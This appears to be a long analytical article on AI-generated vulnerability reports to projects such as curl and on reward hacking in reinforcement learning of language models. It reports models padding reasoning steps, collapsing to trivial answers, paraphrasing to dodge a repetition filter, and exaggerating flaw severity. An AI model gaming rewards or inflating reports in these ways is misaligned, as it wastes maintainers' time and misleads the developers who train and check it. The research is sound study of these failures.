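In January 2026, while the bounty was still running, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a security flaw. They brought the year's total to twenty, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026). Stenberg said the main goal of ending the bounty was to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, whether or not AI wrote them.

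The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. In a weekly email, *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that reports had become less frequent but that it was too early to draw conclusions. Some AI slop had already reached the new inbox. He later wondered whether the move to GitHub was partly responsible for the drop in reports.

GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports. On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* put the rate of reports for the year at a little over twice that of 2025. A week later, *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* gave an average of one report every 20 hours.

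The reports had also improved. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that AI slop has practically disappeared since that spring. In April the team was confirming 15 to 16 percent of reports as flaws, about the same share as before the decline. When a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

The table compares the main facts with the two explanations.

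| What happened | Does the reward explain it? | Does cheap writing explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–23: few problems, about 15% valid | No, curl was already paying | Yes, writing still took effort |
| 2025: valid rate below 5% | Not by itself, since payments barely changed | Yes |
| 2025: no rise at Ruby, Node or Rails | No, they paid too | No, the same tools were available |
| February 2026: fewer reports | Yes, but the move to GitHub could too | No |
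| From March 2026: twice the 2025 rate, unpaid | No | Partly |
| From March 2026: 15–16% valid | Possibly, if unpaid researchers send fewer long shots | No |

The return to a higher valid rate suggests that a third cause was AI becoming much better at finding real flaws. This improvement began while curl was still paying bounties. In August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team sent curl the first accurate report that seemed to come from AI. The next month Joshua Rogers, a researcher using an AI tool called ZeroPath, sent a long list of possible problems, and the curl team merged about 50 fixes from it.

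Other projects saw the same improvement in 2026. More than twenty confirmed it in Stenberg's informal poll, including Ruby, whose reports had not risen in 2025. A Node.js maintainer agreed, according to *New problem*, a report on the change in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen. Stenberg told the magazine that many of the affected projects weren't on HackerOne. Ending curl's bounty can't have improved other projects' reports, so better tools are the more likely cause.

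If reports doubled and the valid rate rose from 5 to 15.5 percent, curl received about six times as many reports of real flaws as before. It also received about 80 percent more reports that did not identify real flaws, although many of those described ordinary bugs. A project can therefore get a flood of reports without paying for any. We can't tell from curl's case whether a bounty in 2026 would have also brought back the worthless reports.

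### Bugcrowd's three weeks

Bugcrowd's experience in March 2026 suggests that bounties might cause floods of weak reports. The company reported that its queue grew by 334 percent over three weeks, in the same month that curl's unpaid reports improved. It blames reports with thin evidence, copied templates and no real validation. If better tools had ended weak reports everywhere, Bugcrowd, which offers money for reports, should have received fewer of them.

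The comparison is loose because Bugcrowd and curl receive reports on different kinds of software from different people. Bugcrowd also gives the growth in its queue, not in the number of reports arriving. Suppose its staff can check 100 reports a week, normally receive 100, and have 100 waiting. If 211 a week arrive for three weeks, the queue grows by about 334 percent, though arrivals have slightly more than doubled.

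Bugcrowd introduced four measures:

- permanent bans for "submission farming";
- a 30-day suspension after ten invalid reports in a row;
- an identity check at the same point;
- rules against squatting when a new programme launches.

People who know the suspension rule can avoid it by submitting one valid report after every nine worthless ones, so that they never reach ten worthless reports in a row. The rule can also suspend honest researchers. If each of a researcher's reports has a 15 percent chance of being valid, there is about a 20 percent chance that the first ten will all be invalid.

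Bugcrowd sells bounty programmes and the checking that goes with them, so it has a commercial reason to blame AI instead of bounties. Its figures don't separate the effects of AI and bounties, because they include no unpaid programmes.

### An AI system at the top of HackerOne

An AI system can submit many reports without most of them being worthless. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, entered its system on HackerOne and reached first place in the US ranking in 2025. That August, XBOW (2025) announced that it was first worldwide. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* breaks down the outcomes of nearly 1,060 reports.

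| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (acknowledged but mostly not resolved) | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

XBOW doesn't publish a valid rate, but these figures give a range. Companies had reached a verdict on 886 reports and accepted 433 of them (49 percent) as new flaws. Duplicates also describe real flaws, and counting them as valid raises the rate to 72 percent. XBOW claims that programme owners confirmed every submission as real, which doesn't fit the 245 reports marked informative or not applicable.

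The system's reports were checked before submission. To confirm one common type of website flaw, for example, a browser visited the site and tested whether the attack code ran. XBOW's staff also reviewed each report to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, credits its success to fixed, non-AI checks and warns against trusting a language model that claims to have found a flaw.

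Bounties were probably not XBOW's main motive. Most of its 303 triaged reports went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which usually pay nothing. XBOW describes the ranking as a benchmark for its product, and first place was also good advertising. HackerOne's Reputation points also reward this kind of volume, because submitters lose no points for a report closed as "informative", as 209 of XBOW's 245 rejected reports were.

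### When the reports are right but trivial

On 5 November 2026, Anthropic sent curl 45 reports of security flaws in a single email. The project had asked for them by joining OSS Scanner, a free service that uses Anthropic's AI to search open-source code. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
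| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The change recommended in the wrong report would have introduced the flaw it was meant to prevent. But 41 of the 45 reports were about real problems. So 11 percent of the reports were valid if only security flaws count, and 91 percent if any real problem counts. In this batch, 80 percent of the reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43 percent of curl's reports earlier in 2026. The team had recently become stricter about what it counts as a flaw.

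Most of these bugs had never troubled a user. Stenberg complains that AI models try strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, then treat every small discrepancy as a security flaw. A charge for wrong reports would reduce such reports only slightly if the team accepts that the bugs are real. The company in the earlier example valued every valid report at 1, but a real bug that affects nobody may be worth less than the time it takes to check.

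The volume had already worn out the team. In May 2026, reports arrived four to five times as often as in 2024, and Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them. The project refused all security reports in July. Stenberg writes that within days the maintainers felt relief and returned to features and code they had neglected. No emergency came up during the month.

Permanently ignoring reports would be dangerous. In September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The project brought its next release forward to fix it.

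The curl team also can't simply dismiss minor flaws. If it refuses to give a real flaw a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else can assign one. Each new entry also prompts security teams around the world to update their software, which is work that neither the researcher nor the curl team has to do.

Since 26 October, the project has asked researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity in its public GitHub tracker. Over 90 percent of submissions in the past few years fell below high severity. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites outsiders to comment on each report, propose fixes and challenge the team's verdicts. Public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, so reports of more serious flaws stay private. Stenberg doesn't expect public handling to reduce the work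 per report, but hopes more people will share it.

### Anthropic's ledger of flaws

Human time is also short in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's larger search for flaws in important software, which began in April 2026. Bounties are an unlikely motive, since Anthropic hires outside firms to check what its models find. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, shown below as of 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
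|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms judged valid | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

A week later, the security company VulnCheck published a critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The ledger listed another 4,866 findings as reported to maintainers but not fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

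VulnCheck stressed that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The ledger probably understates the fixes. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed 202, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By November, the dashboard figure had risen by 208 and the ledger figure by 15. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, finds that VulnCheck's criticism is partly correct and partly based on a misreading. It adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

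Even on the higher count, maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. The share of valid reports may be higher, because a real flaw can wait months for a fix. But the 94 percent that outside firms judged valid overstates how many were useful, since it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The models also exaggerated severity. By Garrity's count, among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

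Anthropic's own checking held back most of its findings. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human validation as the company's bottleneck. If Anthropic had reported every finding, maintainers would have received more than seven times as many. It did send 3,225 findings without outside review, partly because some maintainers asked for them that way. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic later found that many of the findings it had reported duplicated others of its own, and it removed the duplicates from its totals.

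### Assigning bounties at random

An experiment has to vary both money and the effort of reporting to separate the effect of bounties from the effect of easy writing. A platform could recruit open-source projects and randomly choose half of them to pay bounties. Within each half, it could randomly choose some projects to require extra effort from reporters. That could be a short live conversation about the flaw, which would still take the reporter's own time. A working demonstration would no longer be enough, since Stenberg notes that AI can now produce one with a prompt or two.

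If money drives weak reports, paying projects should get more of them whether or not they require a conversation. If weak reports increase because they are easy to write, the increase should appear in all projects that require no conversation, including those that don't pay. The thresholds in the first table imply that most weak reports would go to projects that pay and require no conversation.

Distinguishing a group in which 5 percent of reports are valid from one in which 15 percent are would take about 140 reports per group, or somewhat more because reports to the same project tend to be similar. Measuring volume is harder because researchers can move between projects. Suppose that without bounties, the paid and unpaid groups would each have received 50 weak reports. If researchers send 20 of the unpaid group's reports to paid projects instead, the counts become 70 and 30, even though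 the bounties added no reports overall. The platform could address this by offering bounties at a different share of projects in each programming-language community and comparing the communities' totals.

The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards for years, paused its payouts by April 2026. Researchers could test whether bounties cause floods of weak reports by comparing reports before and after the pause, both at projects the fund had supported and at similar projects it had not. They would have to account for the surge in reports that seems to have contributed to the pause.

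The other change is curl's October rule, under which the team now closes HackerOne reports of minor flaws as "informative" and asks researchers to resubmit them on GitHub. Minor flaws therefore no longer earn HackerOne points, though researchers still get public credit for them. If minor reports from individual researchers fall more at curl than at similar projects that stayed on HackerOne, the points were probably part of the reason researchers submitted them.

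## Do models trained on summed rewards learn to pad?

Reinforcement learning changes a language model to make highly rewarded answers more likely, so if padding raises the reward, the model will tend to pad. Bug hunters, by contrast, can ignore HackerOne points if they don't care about them.

The usual aim of this training is a sum. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write it as the expected total of the rewards over an answer,

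J = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

where H is the maximum length. If the only reward comes at the end, for a correct final answer, the total has one term and extra steps add nothing to it. But a single reward gives the model little information about which steps helped. Developers therefore sometimes add a process reward model, a second model that scores each reasoning step. Each step is then an action, and an answer with more steps has more scores to add up.

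### Agents that went in circles

Researchers met this problem long before language models. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their account that the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

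OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar case in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

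Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as a measure of how close it is to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the weight on the next step's reward compared with this one's. With no discounting of later rewards, γ is 1 and the bonus is simply the change in potential.

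Klassen illustrates this with a rider on a line of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move between positions scores -1, and the move from the last position to the goal scores 100. The table compares a bonus of 3 for every move forward with a bonus based on potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9.

| Bonus | Move forward | Move back | Forward and back again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 for each move forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
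| Change in potential | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the plain bonus, every round trip earns 1, so the rider does best never to finish. With potentials, the move back loses the 3 that the move forward gained, and a round trip costs 2 again. The same cancelling happens on any route. From the first position to the fourth, the bonuses add up to

(Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) + (Φ₄ − Φ₃) = Φ₄ − Φ₁,

and a detour adds nothing because every gain in potential along it has a matching loss.

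The general proof uses the same idea. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Potential-based bonuses change it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus changes the best policy in some environment.

DeepMind (2020) gives CoastRunners as an example of a bonus that wasn't potential-based. A designer could fix it by awarding points for the boat's position along the course and taking them back if the boat turned around. Potential-based bonuses are still useful because they give the agent feedback long before it finishes. Klassen suggests choosing potentials that estimate the future reward from each state.

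### Paying for every reasoning step

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found the same behaviour in language models. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. It received a reward for a correct final answer, plus up to 1 for each reasoning step, as scored by a process reward model.

Answers grew much longer and accuracy fell. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", and some later steps contained only a single word or an emoji. Its total score was 146.42, and each step could earn at most 1 point, so it wrote well over 100 steps.

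The reward model gave the late steps low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20. But a sum rewards any step that scores above zero, just as it rewarded the agent for filing bug reports with a 0.05 chance of being valid. The empty early steps scored above 0.9, partly because of how Gao and colleagues made the training labels. They had a model finish the solution eight times from each step, and labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A model can still reach the right answer after a needless step, so even a perfect predictor of these labels would give that step a high score.

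Gao and colleagues tried two corrections. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

min(r − η, 0).

A good step then scores zero and a poor one loses points, so padding can't raise the total. Cursor similarly penalized rejected suggestions, but it also rewarded accepted ones.

The other correction, called Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's. The next-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing beyond the reward for a correct answer. Suppose five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Their rewards become 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. The total stays at 0.9 however many steps the model inserts after the first, because the later scores cancel, much as the potentials do on the rider's route.

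The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the model always writes its most likely next word.

| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Correct final answers only | 30.6% |
| Final answers plus summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Final answers plus clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Final answers plus differences | 30.7% |
| Final answers plus both corrections | 31.4% |

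The 11.2 percent comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because the model got worse after that. Both corrections prevented the collapse, but even together they improved on rewarding final answers alone by less than one percentage point. The combination also helped the five other models that Gao and colleagues trained, except for one model on one measure. The case against the plain sum is therefore much stronger than the case for using step scores at all.

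They also tested two better-known remedies on solutions they had padded themselves: a fixed penalty for each step, and length normalization, which adjusts the total for the solution's length. With either one, a padded solution could still score higher than the original. If the penalty is 0.25, a filler step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.65 to the total. With an average, as described earlier, repeating a sentence raises the score whenever that sentence scores above the answer's current average.

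### Scoring an answer by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum with a minimum. They trained their reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of solutions in which people marked each step as right or wrong. The model gives positive scores to steps that look right and negative scores to steps that look wrong.

The usual method values step t by adding its score to those of all later steps:

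r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_n.

Cheng and colleagues instead use

min(r_t, …, r_n)

for every step up to and including the worst one, and zero for the steps after it. People who use process reward models to choose among finished answers often judge each answer by its worst step already, and Cheng and colleagues wanted training to match.

They illustrate the difference with an example from training, a nine-step answer to a question about rotating a complex number. The first three steps discuss the problem and the other six try to solve it. The table shows the reward model's scores and the undiscounted value each rule assigns.

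| Step | Score | Value under the sum | Value under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The answer is wrong, yet the sum encourages the model to write the three thinking steps and discourages it from writing the six that attempt a solution. The minimum discourages every step up to the worst one. In training, Cheng and colleagues used a smoothed version that multiplies each score by a weight,

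exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T),

and then adds the results as usual. When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. They set T at 0.1.

They trained three models from the Qwen2.5 family on about 8,000 MATH problems. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five mathematics tests.

| Reward in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Summed step scores, with or without some final answers | About 30% at step 80 |
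| Correct final answers only | 48.3% |
| Minimum step score only | 49.3% |
| Minimum, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Both runs with summed scores collapsed at training step 25, while the runs that used the minimum score stayed stable for more than 200 steps. On one test, models trained with the minimum reached the same accuracy as those trained on final answers alone in about 30 percent as many steps. That figure excludes the work of building the reward model, which needed a large set of human judgments.

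The lead of 53.3 over 48.3 is less reliable than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 questions, where accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 percent. The other two models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points from the same combination, and their gains were spread more evenly across the tests. Cheng and colleagues report scores for the best saved version from each run, so these figures leave out any later decline.

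### Three ways to collapse

Only one of the three collapses that Cheng and colleagues describe comes from summing rewards. In that collapse, the model discussed problems without solving them. When asked to add three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps explaining how, the last of which was to add the results, but it never calculated anything.

In another collapse, the model put its whole answer into a single step after Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average score per step in other answers from each step's score. The subtraction penalized every step. Because the reward model treated a blank line as the end of a step, the model stopped leaving blank lines. An agent that files ten bug reports as five documents gets around a limit on the number of documents in the same way. Cheng and colleagues fixed the collapse by making the comparison per token (a word or piece of a word) and dividing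 by a fixed maximum length.

The remaining collapse happened under the minimum rule. After 270 training steps on step scores alone, the model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues blame the design of the reward model, which scores each step without access to later steps, so its score can't reflect that "Thank you" is the whole answer.

Using the minimum strengthens the incentive to exploit this weakness. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the safest answer is a very short one. If each step has an independent 95 percent chance of looking right, the steps of a ten-step solution have only a 60 percent chance of all looking right. The minimum therefore favors stopping early, as does an average, which rewards an agent for stopping after its best action. Adding a point for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems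 prevented the collapse, since "Thank you" doesn't earn that point.

A model can still pad when its score is the lowest step reward, because repeating a correct step doesn't lower the score. In one run that rewarded final answers and doubled the step rewards, a few long, repetitive answers passed the automatic correctness check at training step 361. Training collapsed four steps later. Cheng and colleagues tried using a program to detect repeated text and giving those answers no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

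### How dividing by length can lengthen answers

An average over tokens can also make answers longer. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a training method that DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1-Zero. It samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. An answer with reward R gets an advantage of

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in an answer with advantage A gets a weight of roughly A/length.

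R1-Zero's answers became steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign of better reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the division by length caused part of the increase. Suppose a group has two correct answers that earn 1 each and two wrong ones that earn 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. If one wrong answer is 100 tokens long and the other is 1,000, their penalties differ as follows.

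| Wrong answer | Penalty per token under GRPO | Penalty per token after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.010 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

GRPO penalises each token of the long answer only a tenth as much, so among wrong answers the training favours long ones. Among correct answers, it favours short ones. The bias towards length should therefore be greatest on hard questions, where most answers are wrong.

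Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. It can instead divide every answer by the same constant, which is 1,000 in the table. Both answers then lose the same amount per token. The numbers in the last column are smaller, but this doesn't matter because developers can change the overall size of each training step.

To test the correction, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with the corrected method, Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer with both methods as the reward rose, but once the reward began to level off, they kept growing only with GRPO. On five test sets, wrong answers were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, with no loss of accuracy. Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from each.

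The problem also affected programs for PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't divide by answer length. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source PPO programs and found that all five divided by length anyway. The 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* lists seven other training methods that now leave this division out.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested a simpler way of training and found further evidence that wrong answers cause the growth. Models that learned from both correct and wrong answers wrote longer answers than models that learned only from correct ones.

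The size of the effect is less clear. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early stage of GRPO training with a later one on 100 school mathematics problems. Wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, or about 5 percent, while correct ones stayed at 212. Wrong answers were already about a third longer than correct ones at the early stage. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers under GRPO tended to be longer. Much of that gap may come from the questions, since hard questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

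Giving every token the same weight doesn't guarantee short answers either. In the example, the corrected method gives a correct answer of 1,000 tokens ten times the total weight of a correct answer of 100 tokens. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a model with a trillion parameters, attributes what it calls length inertia to this kind of weighting. Answers kept growing even on simple questions that the model already got right on its first attempt. When the length limit was 32,000 tokens instead of 16,000, answers were nearly twice as long but earned only slightly more reward.

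But long wrong answers also get ten times the total push, in the opposite direction, so equal weights don't necessarily lengthen answers overall. *Ring-Zero* varied the length limit but not the weighting, so it doesn't show how much of the growth the weighting caused. Its results do show that models use extra room when length isn't penalized.

### Long factual answers

Developers can reward a model that writes biographies for the share of its claims that are correct, which is an averaged score, or for the number that are correct, which is a summed score. If the model could include ten claims, with the same levels of confidence as for the ten bug reports, it would again score best on the share by including one safe claim, and on the number by including all ten.

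The F1 score, a standard compromise, combines the share of claims that are correct with coverage, which here means the number of correct claims divided by the number K that a reader wants. For C correct claims out of n, it simplifies to

F1 = 2C/(n + K),

as long as C is no greater than K. The table uses a K of 6.

| Claims included | Share correct | Number correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.26 |
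| 3 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 0.44 |

The model does best with five claims, so the compromise works well here, but it works badly when a model knows little about the person. Adding a claim raises F1 whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1, so a model with a low score can raise it by adding claims that are probably false. If the model is 30 percent sure of one claim and 10 percent sure of nine others, its F1 is highest when it includes all ten, and nearly nine of them will be false on average.

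Deducting a third of a point for each wrong claim would reduce this model's answer to one claim and the better-informed model's to five. It wouldn't prevent padding with true but trivial claims, such as that the person was born and went to school. As with the minor bugs that burdened curl, the developer would need to award fewer points for these or limit the length of the answer.

### Rubric totals and length

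A grading rubric lists the points that a good answer should make, and the grader adds up those it finds. Each item counts only once, so repeating a point doesn't raise the score. Padding can still raise it if the model doesn't know which points are on the list. Suppose a rubric has five items, an answer has already met three, and each further paragraph has a 10 percent chance of meeting another. Each further paragraph then raises the expected score by about 0.1 points and carries no penalty, however little it helps the reader.

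Grading errors make padding more rewarding. If each irrelevant paragraph has an independent 5 percent chance of leading an AI grader to credit a missing item, then twenty such paragraphs have a 64 percent chance of earning at least one undeserved point. Dividing the total by five to give a percentage doesn't help, because the divisor stays the same however long the answer is.

Deducting more than 0.1 points per paragraph would remove the incentive to pad in this example. It could also discourage useful paragraphs, since few rubrics list everything a reader might need. Deducting points for wrong or irrelevant statements is more precise, but the grader then has to judge the whole answer instead of only looking for the items on the rubric.

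### The combining rule or the judge?

Training can collapse because of how rewards are combined or because the reward model makes mistakes. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of the sum with the minimum separates these causes best, because both sets of runs used the same reward model and differed only in the combining rule. Training failed at step 25 with the sum and remained stable past step 200 with the minimum.

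Summed scores are also larger than a minimum, so size could explain part of the difference. In the runs that included some final answers, the single point for a correct answer counted for less beside a large total. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that size is not the whole explanation. When they rescaled the step scores to a standard range before adding them up, accuracy was 29.7 percent after two passes through the data but fell to 12.4 percent by the fifth. The model trained on differences, with the same reward model, finished at 30.7 percent.

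The GRPO experiments used a program, not a learned reward model, to compare each final answer with the correct one. They therefore isolate the effect of the training formula, but they don't separate the effects of the two divisions that Liu and colleagues removed together. CoastRunners is similar, because the game counted every target correctly. By contrast, the reward model contributed heavily to the "Thank you" answers, and the program that checked final answers contributed heavily to the repetitive ones by accepting them.

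The same sum can work well if the judge scores each step by how much it changes the estimated chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose a reward model put that chance at 0.3 at the start, 0.5 after the first step, 0.5 after a needless second step, and 0.9 after the third. The steps would earn 0.2, 0 and 0.4. These are potential-based rewards, so padding would earn nothing as long as the estimates were accurate.

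A researcher could rule out the judge's mistakes by training models on proofs in Lean, where a computer checks every step. One group of models would earn a point for each valid step, and the other only for a finished proof. If summing causes padding even with a perfect judge of validity, the first group's proofs should come to include many true statements that the theorem doesn't need.

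## What do merged pull requests and benchmark totals measure?

A computer can check a Lean proof without help, but people still review much of the code that AI agents write, usually through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change sent to a program's maintainers, who can merge it, making it part of the program, or close it without merging. Each pull request is therefore an action, the time spent reviewing it is the main burden of checking it, and the share that maintainers merge is a rough valid rate.

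### Three ways to rank two agents

Suppose agent A opens 100 pull requests and agent B opens 10. Maintainers merge 40 of A's and 8 of B's. Each merged change saves the maintainers four hours of work, and they review every pull request.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number merged | 40 | 8 | A |
| Share merged | 40% | 80% | B |
| Hours saved, if a review takes one hour | 60 | 22 | A |
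| Hours saved, if a review takes two hours | −40 | 12 | B |

Agent A is more useful if a review takes less than about 85 minutes, and agent B if it takes longer. Neither the number merged nor the share merged includes review time, so the maintainers can't tell from either one which agent is more useful to them.

Agents can quickly raise the number of pull requests. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, describe a developer who opened 164 pull requests in three days with an agent, after opening 176 in three years without one. The agent's changes were less likely than the developer's earlier ones to alter the structure of the code.

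### How often maintainers accept agents' work

Li and colleagues built AIDev, the first large dataset of pull requests by coding agents. It covers 456,535 pull requests from five agents, about 90 percent of them by OpenAI's Codex. To compare agents with people, they used 7,122 agent pull requests from projects with more than 500 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) and 6,628 human ones from the same group of projects.

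| Author | Merged | Closed without merging | Merged, leaving out those still open | Median hours to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% | 3.9 |
| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% | 0.3 |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% | 6.9 |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% | 2.4 |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% | 2.2 |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% | 17.2 |

Humans rank first whether or not undecided pull requests are counted, but the order of the agents changes. Copilot ranks last when all pull requests are included, partly because nearly 30 percent of its had no decision yet. Without the undecided ones, it ranks above Devin.

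Later studies of AIDev data show how much such choices matter. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives Copilot an acceptance rate of 45 percent. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives 68 percent, but counts only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with permissive licences.

The dataset has since doubled, to 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 projects, according to *AIDev* (2026). An expanded sample running to October 2025 has 71,677 pull requests from six agents, and Codex wrote half of them. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) warns that a pattern in the pooled data can therefore differ from the pattern for each agent.

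The mix of projects can mislead in the same way. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared pull requests for code that sets up servers and networks. The last column of the table compares pull requests within the same project, after adjusting for size, month and the tool used.

| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Merged | Difference from humans in the same project |
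|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | – |
| Agent, not disclosed | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Agent, disclosed | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

Undisclosed agents have the highest merge rate overall but do worse than humans within a given project, so they must work more often in projects that merge nearly everything. In many of these projects, developers are probably merging the work of their own agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a similar result for Claude Code, whose pull requests fared worse than those the same people wrote themselves in the same projects.

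A rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7 percent of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear failures by the agent.

### Merged without a human review

A merge doesn't always mean a person checked the code either. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that in AIDev's sample of projects with over 100 stars, only 39.7 percent of agent pull requests drew a review or comment from another account. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the share of agent pull requests without any review fell from over 50 percent to about 12 percent by February 2026, slightly below the share for human pull requests.

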